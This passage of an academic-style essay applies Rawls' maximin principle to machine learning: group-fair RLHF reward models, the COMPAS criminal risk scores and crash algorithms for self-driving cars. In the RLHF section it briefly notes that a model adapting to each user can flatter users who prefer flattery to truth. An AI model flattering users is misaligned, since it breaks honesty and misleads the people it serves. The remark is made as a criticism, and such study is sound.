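The usual remedy is to normalise the rewards. Poddar and colleagues replace an answer's reward with the chance that the user would prefer it to other answers in the data. If we compare each of the three policies with the other two, Brief scores 94% for A, Layered 55% and Thorough 1%. For B, the scores are 2%, 50% and 98% respectively. Maximin selects Layered again, and adding a constant to B's rewards does not change the result.

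But these scores depend on which answers are in the comparison. Suppose the data include a fourth answer that A rates at 11 and B at −5. Layered's score falls to 37% for A and rises to 67% for B, so A becomes the worse-off group under Layered, although both groups still get the same answers. Srewa and colleagues avoid this by measuring how closely the model's answers match each group's survey responses. This measure means the same thing for every group, but it works only where such responses exist. Relative improvement would also remove the dependence on scale, but it wouldn't show which group is worse off.

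Normalising makes the rule usable because the result no longer depends on an accident of training. But the developer still has to assume that a score of 50% is equally bad for two groups, and should be able to defend that assumption.

### When a small group decides

Maximin ignores the size of groups, so a tiny group can determine the policy. Suppose 1% of users form a group C that dislikes nearly everything, with rewards of 0 for Brief, 0 for Layered and 1 for Thorough. Maximin now selects Thorough instead of Layered. C gains one point, while A, which has almost 90% of users, loses four. Absolute priority for the worst-off group is hard to defend when that group may only be the hardest to please.

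The group's preferences may also be harmful. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a group that wanted unfriendly answers, and MaxMin-RLHF served it about as well as the group that wanted friendly ones. The algorithm would give the same protection to a group that wanted racist answers.

Annotators can also misreport their preferences to gain influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF gives them an incentive to do so. The paper also shows that, under a related method, one annotator who exaggerates can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. Limiting the number of groups in MaxMin-RLHF offers some protection. If the developer allows only two or three groups, a few extreme annotators may not get one of their own. But the limit can also hide a small group with a reasonable complaint.

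One reply is to restrict which preferences count. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes that accuracy, honesty and lawfulness come first, and that models adapt to different values only within those limits. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats preferences as evidence about what a model should do, but not as the final standard, because they can be prejudiced or uninformed. This fits well with Rawls' view that interests have no value if satisfying them requires injustice. His principle of equal liberties also restricts the options before the difference principle applies.

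Such limits deal with the demand for racist answers, if someone with the authority to set them does so, but not with group C, whose tastes are harmless. To handle group C, the developer needs a softer rule than maximin, such as adaptive weights or an average with a floor. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats maximin as the extreme case of a family of rules that includes such compromises. In the example, a floor of 5 for groups above some minimum size would lead to Layered being selected whatever group C wanted, but the developer would have to justify both the floor and the minimum size.

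### Dissatisfaction and disadvantage

Chakraborty and colleagues take their objective from an egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which maximises the lowest individual utility. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) presents this formula as Rawlsian. But Rawls compared people by their primary goods, not their satisfaction. He also held people responsible for their own tastes, so someone who is happy only with expensive things does not count as worse off for that reason.

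One group wanted answers for children and another wanted answers for PhD students. If each got the other's answers, their rewards could be equally low. But a PhD student who gets a simple explanation may only be bored, while a child who gets an expert one learns nothing and so loses something that Rawls might count as an opportunity.

People's choices can even go against their interests. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. Normalising the rewards doesn't fix this, because they still measure satisfaction.

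A Rawlsian developer would have to measure what people can do with the answers, such as whether a child who asks for help with a problem can then solve it. Dissatisfaction may still be useful evidence. If speakers of one dialect rate every answer badly, the model may be misunderstanding their questions, which is a disadvantage by almost any standard. The developer should find out why a group is dissatisfied before giving it priority.

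### A different answer for each user

Often the groups don't need to share a policy. In the example, A could have Brief, with a reward of 9, and B could have Thorough, with a reward of 8. Both groups would get higher rewards than under Layered, and the developer wouldn't have to compare A's rewards with B's. Group C could also have its own policy without lowering the other groups' rewards.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) attributes the gain to choosing an answer after learning who the user is. If nine users in ten prefer one answer and the tenth prefers another, giving everyone the same answer satisfies at most nine, while choosing an answer for each user satisfies all ten.

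Poddar and colleagues' reward model infers a user's preferences from a few earlier comparisons. They tested it on pairs of answers over which two simulated users disagreed, one always choosing the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. A single reward model for both users, based on Llama2-7B, predicted 47% of the choices correctly, and theirs predicted 76%. With four types of user and a smaller model, their method raised accuracy only from 53% to 61%.

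Separate reward models don't guarantee equal service. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) recommends that developers preserve the differences between groups' preferences when fitting rewards, but it studies only reward fitting, not the finished chatbot. A small group still supplies little data, and a model that adapts to each user can flatter users who like flattery.

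Separate policies work best when an answer affects only the person who asked. They can't settle what a model should do when a user asks for help harming someone else, or what a public body's chatbot should tell everyone about a disputed policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that AI systems in general can't align equally with everyone's preferences. It also cites critics who think technical methods for balancing preferences distract from the question of who holds wealth and power, which is closer to the subject of Rawls' principle.

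## Criminal risk scores and the question of what is being distributed

Criminal risk scores are a hard case for the maximin objective, which usually treats accuracy as the good to distribute. A chatbot's reward model is meant to measure what users want, but a risk score is meant to predict reoffending for a court, and a defendant may be better off if the prediction is wrong.

### One risk tool, several verdicts

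Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, compares how different moral principles would judge an imaginary tool for parole decisions. It rates 600 white and 200 Black prisoners:

| | White prisoners | Black prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, would reoffend | 270 | 90 |
| High risk, would not reoffend | 30 | 10 |
| Low risk, would reoffend | 20 | 50 |
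| Low risk, would not reoffend | 280 | 50 |

A high rating is right 90% of the time in both groups. This equal accuracy would satisfy someone who holds designers responsible only for what they intend, and the company behind COMPAS, a commercial risk score, defended its product on similar grounds. Someone who wants to compensate people for harm would look instead at prisoners who would not reoffend. The tool gives a high rating to 10% of the white prisoners in that group and 17% of the Black prisoners. A principle of desert might require the tool to treat people alike if they would behave alike. The tool fails that test too, because it gives a high rating to 93% of white reoffenders but only 64% of Black ones. Leben also considers utilitarianism and maximin, which the paper calls "prioritarian".

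An imperfect tool can't equalise all three percentages if the groups reoffend at different rates, because they are linked:

```
share of non-reoffenders rated high risk  =  (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders)

× (wrong high ratings ÷ right high ratings)

× (share of reoffenders rated high risk)
```

In Leben's example, 70% of Black prisoners and 48% of white prisoners would reoffend, so the first factor differs between the groups. If the second factor is the same for both, at least one of the two remaining percentages has to differ between them.

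Leben's Black prisoners are worse off on accuracy and on both kinds of mistake, but real data can point in different directions. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a medium or high score as "higher risk". These percentages follow from its counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Worse result |
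|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.8% | 67.0% | Black |
| Non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% | Black |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% | White |

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly affected the three measures in the table.

The maximin model that Diana and colleagues trained on COMPAS data minimised the largest overall error for any group, so it counted a missed reoffender and a false alarm as equally bad. The Rawls classifier of Shah and colleagues would separate the two mistakes and start with the largest of the four error rates, the 47.7% of white reoffenders who were missed. To reduce that rate, it would rate more white defendants as higher risk, which would make the "worst-served" group more likely to go to jail.

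### Accuracy is not the good

Accuracy isn't one of Rawls' primary goods. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) notes that researchers often describe accuracy as a resource that a model allocates, but argues that it is only a means to other things. For example, more accurate face recognition for a minority may mainly help the police to watch its members. If a better version of COMPAS gave higher ratings to half of the 461 white reoffenders that the current version missed, accuracy for white defendants would rise by about 9 points. But the change would affect only those roughly 230 defendants, who would be more likely to be in jail.

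Mistakes can do serious harm too. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) lists false identifications, unnecessary stops and fatal shootings among the harms caused by policing errors, and argues that they fall disproportionately on minorities. A developer therefore has to consider both accuracy and what each correct or wrong prediction does to people.

Better predictions can also widen the gap between groups. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, study systems that rank people for scarce public resources. They derive this relationship:

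```
D  ∝  exp( t · ρ · Δ )
```

D is the relative disparity between two groups, t is the cut-off for selection, which rises with scarcity, ρ is how accurately the system ranks people, and Δ is the underlying gap between the groups. If t is 2 and Δ is 0.5, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the disparity about 1.5 times as large. Moon and colleagues checked the relationship in simulations and in data from Canadian child welfare and US cancer care. A wider disparity isn't automatically worse under the difference principle. In cancer care, it may mean that referrals reach the patients who need them most. But selection in child welfare can bring unwanted intervention in a family, so a more accurate ranking may concentrate a burden.

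A Rawlsian can reply by keeping the maximin rule and replacing accuracy with a better measure of benefit. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) proposes giving a value to each combination of decision and true outcome, then comparing what members of each group can expect. Leben supplies some values for parole, which are invented for illustration:

| Outcome | Value to prisoner | Value to public | Total |
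|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffender detained | −100 | 400 | 300 |
| Non-reoffender detained | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Reoffender released | 100 | −400 | −300 |
| Non-reoffender released | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If a high rating always led to detention, and COMPAS defendants had the same values at stake, the average per person would be:

| | White | Black | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leben's example, prisoners only | −5 | −5 | Tie |
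| Leben's example, public included | 162 | 75 | Black |
| COMPAS, defendants only | 16 | −39 | Black |
| COMPAS, public included | 23 | 51 | White |

The average prisoner does equally well in both groups, even though the tool is 92% accurate for Leben's white prisoners and only 70% accurate for the Black ones. This is because the tool detains half of each group, 10% of them wrongly, and a released prisoner benefits whether or not the prediction was right.

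When the COMPAS figures include effects on the public, white defendants become the worse-off group, because each correctly detained reoffender adds 300 to their group's total and COMPAS rates more Black reoffenders as higher risk. This credits Black defendants with a benefit that mostly goes to other people. A developer can avoid the mistake by recording the public's gains and losses separately.

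Changing the good being distributed also makes the choice of values decisive. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) applied different sets of values to COMPAS data. The best cut-off for detaining people was a predicted risk of 85% under one set and 15% under another. Replacing accuracy with a better good is still the right reply, but someone has to defend the values publicly, and the training data can't determine them.

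### Defendants, victims and everyone else

A table of prediction errors covers only the people the tool scores. The tool also affects victims, prisoners' families, and taxpayers who pay to jail people unnecessarily, and leaving them out changes what maximin requires.

Under Leben's values, every prisoner does better when released, so if only prisoners count, the maximin policy is to release them all. If we compare all individuals, including victims, and one victim bears all 400 units of harm from a crime, that victim is the worst-off person. The maximin policy is then to detain anyone who might reoffend.

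Leben instead adds the prisoner's and the public's values. The worst outcome is then releasing a reoffender, at −300, whereas for prisoners alone it was wrongful detention, at −200. Leben also suggests counting the wrongful detention of a Black prisoner 1.4 times as much, because it prolongs deprivation in Black communities, which brings it to −280. A weight above 1.5 would make it the worst outcome again, so a small change in a number nobody can measure would reverse the tool's priorities.

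Rawls' own method offers a better reply, because he compared people's prospects over a lifetime, not how they fare after one event. A resident of a poor neighbourhood may have some chance of being arrested, of becoming a victim of crime, and of losing income because a family member is jailed. A legislature could compare policies by their effect on such a resident's overall prospects. This would not rule out detention or release in advance, but it would require evidence that a risk dataset doesn't contain, such as how much crime detention prevents and how often it causes people to lose their jobs.

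### Individuals hidden by a group average

Even if the good is well chosen, a developer who looks only at averages can overlook some people. Suppose people in group A lose an average of 10 days each to wrongful detention, and people in group B lose an average of 12. The maximin objective, applied to these averages, favours B. But everyone in B may have lost 12 days, while 95 of every 100 people in A lost none and the other five lost 200 days each.

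Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, make this objection to the group-based maximin rule of Martinez and colleagues, which Diana and colleagues also use. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, puts it another way, saying that the rule is Rawlsian between groups but utilitarian within them, since it lets one member's gain cancel another's loss.

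Applying maximin to individuals has its own problem, because one outlier can determine the whole model. Rigobon therefore proposes a compromise between the average and the worst individual loss:

```
choose θ to minimise  (1/λ) · ln( average over people of exp( λ · loss ) )
```

Suppose nine people have a loss of 0.1 and a tenth has a loss of 1. The ordinary average is 0.19. Rigobon's formula gives 0.24 when λ is 1, 0.77 when it is 10 and 0.98 when it is 100, so a higher λ gives more weight to the tenth person.

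Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of people instead. They add a separate check for whether some groups are more likely than others to be in that 5%. In their example, six workers earn between €10 and €60 an hour. The lowest wage is the same in both distributions they compare, but in one the three lowest-paid workers all belong to a marginalised group. Maximin and leximin both rank the two distributions equally.

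For risk scores, the 5% measure works only with a harm that varies in degree, such as days in jail. COMPAS is wrong about more than a third of defendants, so if every mistake counts as 1 and every correct prediction as 0, the worst-off 5% will all have a 1, as they would under almost any alternative model.

Group averages have a basis in Rawls, who also compared representative people, as Hertweck and colleagues concede. But he used them to compare broad social positions. A developer who uses group averages to judge detention could overlook five people who each spent 200 days in jail needlessly.

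Protecting groups can also mean treating similar individuals differently. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) notes that a single cut-off gives two defendants with the same risk the same decision, whatever their group. Equalising error rates between groups may require a different cut-off for each. The paper discusses an index that splits total unfairness into unfairness between groups and unfairness within them, which would at least show when reducing one had increased the other.

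### People outside the definition of the least advantaged

Rawls counts only people who take a full part in economic life among the least advantaged. Read literally, this restriction could exclude many prisoners, who can't do so while they are in prison. The philosophers Eva Kittay, Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen make the more familiar criticism, which is about people with severe disabilities.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls agreed that it would be unfair to use the same index of primary goods for seriously disabled people as for others. He relied on separate principles, some of which he left unspecified, to cover their health care and special assistance. A developer who adopts only the difference principle omits those principles.

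Lundgard argues that machine learning also inherits a bias from measuring resources. A hiring platform might send timed application tests to promising candidates and, in an effort to be fair, send extra tests to disabled people. A blind candidate whose screen reader can't open the tests would gain nothing from the extra ones, although the platform's records would show a generous allocation. Something similar could happen with COMPAS, which is partly based on a questionnaire that defendants answer when they are booked into jail. A defendant with an intellectual disability might misunderstand the questions and get a misleading score.

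Sen and Nussbaum would compare people's *capabilities*, meaning their real opportunities to do and be things they value. Lundgard adapts this idea to machine learning in five steps:

1. Choose the relevant capabilities together with the people affected.
2. Choose indicators for each capability, which may include written testimony.
3. Convert the indicators to a scale from 0 to 1, where that makes sense.
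4. Combine them into an overall measure.
5. Redesign the system until everyone reaches a baseline, then raise the baseline.

Maximin is hard to apply to capabilities because they don't reduce to a single quantity. Suppose one defendant scores 0.8 for understanding the questionnaire and 0.3 for being able to challenge the result, while another scores 0.4 and 0.6. The second has the lower average, but the first has the lowest single score. Nussbaum observes that without a definite ranking it would be unclear who is least well off, which undermines the argument for the difference principle.

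Lundgard's baseline partly avoids this problem if the developer applies it to each capability separately. With a baseline of 0.5, the court would have to help the first defendant challenge the score and help the second understand the questions, without deciding who was worse off. Averaging the capabilities in step 4 would bring the problem back. Lundgard concludes only that researchers have misapplied Rawls' theory, not that the theory is wrong.

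### Laws, institutions and single decisions

Another objection is that the difference principle was never meant for decisions about individual defendants. Rawls described four stages for applying his principles. People first agree on the principles, then design a constitution, then pass laws, and finally judges and officials apply those laws to particular cases. The difference principle belongs to the third stage, so a judge setting bail would not ask which decision most benefits the least advantaged. Courts also would not use it to overrule a legislature, because Rawls kept it out of the constitution.

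Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, replies that society's basic institutions now consist partly of AI systems, including those that assess people for bail and parole. Rawls applied principles of justice to institutions for two reasons. Some institutions are needed to stop many separate choices from adding up to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing, and some deeply affect people's life chances. Gabriel argues that both reasons now apply to AI systems used in lending, welfare and criminal justice.

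The second condition clearly fits a tool that can help keep someone in jail. The first fits credit and welfare better, since it mainly concerns how income and wealth build up over time. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) also holds that Rawls' ideas apply beyond the institutions he had in mind.

Gabriel's reply is most convincing when applied to the decision to adopt a tool. A legislature or county that chooses a risk model sets a policy for thousands of later cases, much as it would by passing a law. It can reasonably ask whether another model, or no model, would be better for the worst-off. This doesn't mean a judge should apply the difference principle to each defendant.

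Gabriel adds that public institutions must be able to justify their rules to the people who live under them. Developers should therefore test these systems before use and explain their performance in plain language. A county could meet that requirement by publishing both error rates for each group, together with the values it used to choose the cut-off.

### Liberty before the difference principle

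Even if Rawls' theory applies to risk scores, two of its principles take priority over the difference principle. Lundgard objects that researchers have adopted the difference principle and skipped those two. Rigobon acknowledges the order but assumes that liberties and fair opportunity are already secure. That assumption may do little harm in a study of film recommendations, but whether people's liberties and opportunities are secure is the main question about imprisonment.

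*Measuring the right thing* calls the liberty principle "less applicable" to typical algorithms, such as those for hiring or insurance. But the principle is directly relevant to risk scores, because the basic liberties include the freedom and integrity of the person and the protections of the rule of law. Rawls allowed limits on a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty, so a county can't justify jailing more innocent people by pointing to higher accuracy for its worst-served group, or by spending the savings from a cheaper tool on the poor.

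The priority of liberty doesn't forbid all detention, since violent crime also violates the integrity of the person. But the county has to weigh the defendant's liberty against other people's, and it needs evidence that detention prevents serious harm and that less restrictive measures would not. Preventing a minor theft would hardly justify detention, although an arrest for one could count as reoffending in ProPublica's data.

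Liberty also requires officials to apply the law impartially. Gabriel argues that racial bias is as objectionable in an automated system as in an official, and perhaps more so if the system could have done better. The gap between 44.9% and 23.5% in the COMPAS data needs explaining on these grounds, before anyone considers the difference principle. The gap doesn't prove bias by itself, because different rearrest rates can produce such a gap even with the same cut-off for everybody. Those rates may reflect where the police make arrests.

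Rawls' next requirement is fair opportunity. People can lose a job or a place on a course while in jail, so a tool that leads to wrongful detention more often for one group may fail this requirement. Gabriel warns that fair opportunity can conflict with liberty, since liberty seems to require consistent treatment of individuals while fair opportunity may require similar outcomes for groups. Because Rawls puts liberty first, separate cut-offs for each race would be hard to defend even if they helped the worst-off group.

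A version of maximin could still apply to liberty. Rigobon notes that Rawls' first principle somewhat resembles minimax, because an arrangement has to be acceptable to the person with the least liberty. A county might therefore minimise the rate of wrongful detention in the group where it is highest, subject to a limit on serious crime. It would compare losses of liberty with each other, and could not offset them with gains in accuracy or income.

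The difference principle is more useful when a court uses risk scores to offer help. Leben cites a fairness toolkit, Aequitas, that separates punitive uses of a model, where the main concern is wrongly selecting someone, from assistive uses, where the main concern is wrongly leaving someone out. Suppose a county has 100 places on a voluntary job-training programme for people leaving jail. Offering a place takes away nobody's liberty and can improve a person's income and prospects, which are the goods Rawls wanted the principle to distribute. Under the principle, the county would choose the model that does most for the people with the poorest prospects, even if another model predicted rearrest more accurately.

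## Crash decisions in self-driving cars

In a crash, it is easier to say what is being distributed than in a criminal court. Each manoeuvre gives every person involved some chance of survival, and nearly everyone wants that chance to be as high as possible. The philosopher Derek Leben, who later compared principles for parole decisions, proposed a rule for such cases in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). It works in three steps:

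1. Estimate each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre.
2. Find the lowest chance under each manoeuvre.
3. Choose the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. If there is a tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next lowest, and if nothing separates the manoeuvres, choose at random.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) applies the rule to a car with one passenger and four pedestrians in its path:

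| | Passenger's chance | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve into a wall | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

The car brakes because 0.05 is more than 0.01. If the two low figures were swapped, it would swerve. A moving car is unlikely to estimate anyone's chances to within four percentage points, so a small error could determine whether one person or four people probably die.

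The rule can also sacrifice many people's safety for a tiny benefit to one. Suppose ten people are at risk. Manoeuvre A gives each of them a 0.50 chance of survival, while manoeuvre B gives one person 0.49 and the other nine 0.99. The algorithm picks A, with 5.0 expected survivors, over B, with 9.4. Compared with B, A raises one person's chance by one percentage point and lowers the chances of the other nine by 49 points each. The algorithm would make the same choice if there were a thousand others instead of nine.

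### Harsanyi's objections

The economist John Harsanyi made this kind of objection to Rawls decades before the debate about self-driving cars. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) criticizes Rawls for giving the worst-off person absolute priority, no matter how little that person gains or how much everyone else loses.

Harsanyi illustrates the maximin rule with someone in New York who has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst result of staying is a poor job, and the worst result of going is death in a plane crash. The rule therefore requires staying, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

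Leben's algorithm avoids part of this problem by comparing chances of survival instead of possible outcomes. Since anyone might die under either manoeuvre, a rule based only on the worst possible outcome would treat a 0.50 chance of survival the same as a 0.99 chance. The algorithm distinguishes the two, but it still doesn't account for how much other people stand to lose.

Harsanyi applies the difference principle to a case in which two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while patient B has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months of life from the drug. He argues that the principle gives the drug to B, who is worse off, although treatment would do A far more good.

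Whether maximin favours B depends on how we measure the patients' positions. Suppose we count the months they have left, and the drug would leave A with 480 months or B with six. If an untreated patient dies at once, the lowest figure is zero either way, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of A. If instead A would live for five months without the drug and B for one, the lowest figure is one month if we treat A and five if we treat B. Maximin then favours B, although treating B rather than A gives B five more months and A 475 fewer.

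Rawls could reply that his principle doesn't cover medical care, which he left to other principles. Leben can't give that reply, because his algorithm is directly about who survives.

Rawls also defended the priority of the worst-off with Immanuel Kant's idea that we must not treat people merely as means. Harsanyi answers that denying patient B a drug that B never owned doesn't use B for anything. If it did, denying patient A the drug to give B a much smaller benefit would be a worse case of treating someone merely as a means. The nine people who lose 49 points each could make the same argument against manoeuvre A.

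Harsanyi's basic objection to maximin is that it violates *continuity*, a standard requirement of decision theory. Continuity requires that if an excellent job is better than a poor one, and a poor one is better than death, then some risk of death is small enough to make the excellent job worth pursuing. Under maximin, no risk is small enough. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, treats this requirement as central to the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls. Most people seem to accept continuity when they travel by road, since they risk a fatal crash to make ordinary trips.

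### When Rawls thought maximin was reasonable

Rawls agreed that the maximin rule is a poor guide to most decisions under uncertainty. He used it for one unusual decision, in which people in what he called the *original position* choose the principles for their society. They choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their class, talents and plans for life. Each wants to do well, but nobody can favour their own place in society because nobody knows what it will be.

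Rawls gave three conditions that make it reasonable for people in this position to focus on the worst place they might end up in:

- They have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities of the possible outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The alternatives have outcomes they could hardly accept, such as losing their basic liberties.

The flight to Chicago doesn't meet the first two conditions. Accident records give a good estimate of the risk, and the traveller cares a lot about the better job, so Rawls wouldn't recommend maximin there either. Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible results, but argues that it does so only when maximising expected well-being would do about as well.

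The second and third conditions are also demanding. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* objects that, taken literally, they describe people with a single all-or-nothing goal, who want a fixed quantity of goods as a climber wants one pair of boots. The case for maximin is weaker if people would value more than the minimum or could live with somewhat less.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later conceded that the maximin rule alone cannot justify the difference principle. The rule gives people reason to reject a society that might take away their liberty or leave them destitute, but not one that maximises average utility while protecting liberties, opportunities and a decent minimum income, because nobody there risks an outcome they couldn't accept. Against that second society, Rawls relied mainly on reciprocity. He also argued that people who see others prosper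 at their expense may lose self-respect and stop taking part in public life.

Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, takes the older view that the difference principle follows directly from maximin. Rawls' concession matters a great deal for a crash algorithm because strangers in a collision aren't taking part in a shared economy or deciding whether to support its institutions, so the arguments Rawls added later don't obviously apply to them. The case for the algorithm therefore depends much more heavily on the three conditions.

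### Do the conditions hold in a crash?

Rawls' first condition, that people have no reliable probabilities, is hard to combine with an algorithm that needs a probability of survival for everyone. Leben suggests estimating these probabilities from crash records, using each person's speed and angle relative to the car and how well protected they are. The estimates may be poor, but if they are too unreliable to trust, there is no good reason to choose a survival probability of 0.50 over one of 0.49.

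Leben's defence concerns a different probability, the chance of being each of the people involved. Harsanyi assumed that people in the original position should think of themselves as equally likely to be anyone. In the ten-person example, they would then have a 0.94 chance of survival under B and 0.50 under A. Leben agrees that people who knew how many were in each position would reason this way. But he follows Rawls in using a "thick" veil, which also hides those numbers. People behind it would know that B gives somebody a 0.49 chance of survival and somebody else 0.99, but not whether nine people have the higher chance or only one.

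People choosing principles for a whole society have good reason to hide such numbers from themselves. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points out that they would otherwise need to know how many people would belong to each social class under every principle they considered. No one could plausibly know this, but a car can count the people in front of it. Knowing that nine out of ten people do well under B also doesn't help anyone favour themselves, because it doesn't tell them which of the ten they will be.

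Even a cautious person who knew the numbers would choose B. Weithman discusses a rule by the philosopher Lara Buchak that lies between Harsanyi's and Rawls'. It starts with the worst result and adds the possible gain above it, weighted according to its probability. For two possible results, the formula is

```
value  =  worst result  +  r(probability of the better result) × (better result − worst result)
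```

The function r expresses a person's attitude to risk. For a risk-averse person, one of Buchak's examples of r is the square of the probability. If we treat the chance of survival as the result, B is worth 0.49 + 0.81 × 0.50, or about 0.90, and A is worth 0.50. A person would choose A only if they gave a 90% probability a weight of less than 2%.

Rawls' second condition also fails, because someone with a 0.50 chance of survival has a lot to gain from a 0.99 chance. Death is an outcome that people could hardly accept, as the third condition requires, but A still leaves everyone at risk of it and only lowers the worst-off person's chance of dying from 51% to 50%.

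Other crashes fit the last two conditions better. Suppose 100 people are at risk, and one manoeuvre gives each of them a 0.95 chance of survival. Another gives one person a 0.01 chance and the other 99 people a 0.99 chance each. The second manoeuvre has more expected survivors, about 98 against 95, but it raises nobody's chance by more than four percentage points and leaves one person almost certain to die. A reasonable person might therefore choose the first.

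Rawls meant the difference principle for institutions, so it makes more sense to apply it to a law on crash algorithms than to each crash. A legislature would compare people's prospects before anyone knew who would be in which collision. If everybody is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions, a law that requires B gives every road user a 0.94 chance of surviving such a crash, while a law that requires A gives them 0.50. The difference principle then favours B, whereas Leben's algorithm chooses A when it is applied to the crash itself.

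This changes if the same people are always in the worst position. If the person with the 0.49 chance were always a cyclist, and the other nine never were, B would slightly lower cyclists' prospects. The legislature would then have to decide whether cyclists are the least advantaged road users, and whether a crash rule or a separate cycle lane would do more for them.

### Equal deaths and unequal losses

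In his book, Leben also changes how the algorithm handles ties. The original version set aside all tied values at once, so a car that had to kill either one person or five would choose at random. The new version, leximin, sets aside one tied value at a time and so saves the five. In Leben's view, the number of people matters only when their losses are equal.

The ten-person example has no tie, so the change makes no difference there. The change also leaves a sharp jump in the algorithm's choices, where slightly improving a group's chances of survival can make everyone in it much more likely to die. If the car must choose between the certain death of one person and the certain death of five, it saves the five. But if each of the five would instead have a 1% chance of survival, the car saves the one, because 1% is more than zero.

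Another objection is that a chance of survival may not be a primary good, even though survival is. If the car knew who would live, leximin would choose the manoeuvre with fewer deaths, since every death would be an equal loss. In the ten-person example, about five people would die under A. Under B, there would be about a 95% chance of at most one death if each person's fate were independent. The algorithm still chooses A, although B would very probably turn out better by its own standard.

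Leben's general reply, as summarised in Philosophical Disquisitions, is that any moral rule followed consistently will sometimes give counterintuitive results. That is probably true, but it isn't a reason to choose a rule with worse results than the alternatives.

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben predicts that a utilitarian car would have fewer collisions overall but that a maximin car might have fewer fatal ones, and he proposes testing this in simulations. If both cars use the same accurate estimates, the maximin car can't have fewer expected deaths in any single decision, because the utilitarian car always picks the manoeuvre with the fewest. Any advantage would have to come from something else, such as how the two rules respond to errors in the estimates.

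Leben answers a worry about incentives more convincingly. A car that must hit one of two motorcyclists will hit the one with a helmet, who is more likely to survive, and this might discourage people from wearing helmets. Leben replies that ordinary crashes are so much more common than such dilemmas that a helmet would still be worth wearing. The objection isn't specific to maximin, because a utilitarian car would also hit the rider with the helmet.

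The book's general method also measures each person's gain or loss from their situation before the decision. Leben's reason is that it is wrong to make one person worse off to improve the conditions of others. This can change the choice if people start with different chances. Suppose a pedestrian is already lying injured in the road:

| | Pedestrian's chance | Passenger's chance | Lowest chance | Largest loss |
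|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 0.60 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Brake | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Swerve | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The original algorithm swerves because it compares people's absolute positions and ignores where they started. A car that minimises the largest loss, which is a form of the absolute-gain rule, brakes instead. Braking protects the passenger's initial advantage but leaves the worst-off person with a lower chance of survival than swerving would. The original algorithm is therefore closer to Rawls' principle.

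None of these versions distinguishes between killing someone and failing to save them. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. The car can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving everyone else. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, and uses the example to argue against the view that only the amount of harm matters. The example also counts against Leben's later algorithm, because leximin requires the car to kill the motorcyclist if the deaths are certain.

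Real cars may rarely face such choices. Keeling discusses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in such a dilemma, while a faster one probably won't have enough control to choose. Keeling replies that simplified cases can still show what a car's software should value, much as the ideal gas law helps predict how real gases behave although no gas is ideal.

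### Maximin as one consideration among several

Cars also distribute risk in ordinary driving, for example when they choose how closely to pass a cyclist. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner for these everyday decisions. It compares many possible paths and avoids any that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no other option. It scores the remaining paths on comfort, progress and risk, and the risk score combines four principles:

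- a low average risk for all road users
- small differences between their risks
- a low value for the greatest harm anyone could suffer, which is the maximin part
- less weight for the risks of people who are responsible for the danger

The worst-off person no longer has absolute priority, because a large enough benefit to others can outweigh the maximin part. But that part is closer to the Chicago example than Leben's algorithm is, because it ignores how likely the harm is:

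```
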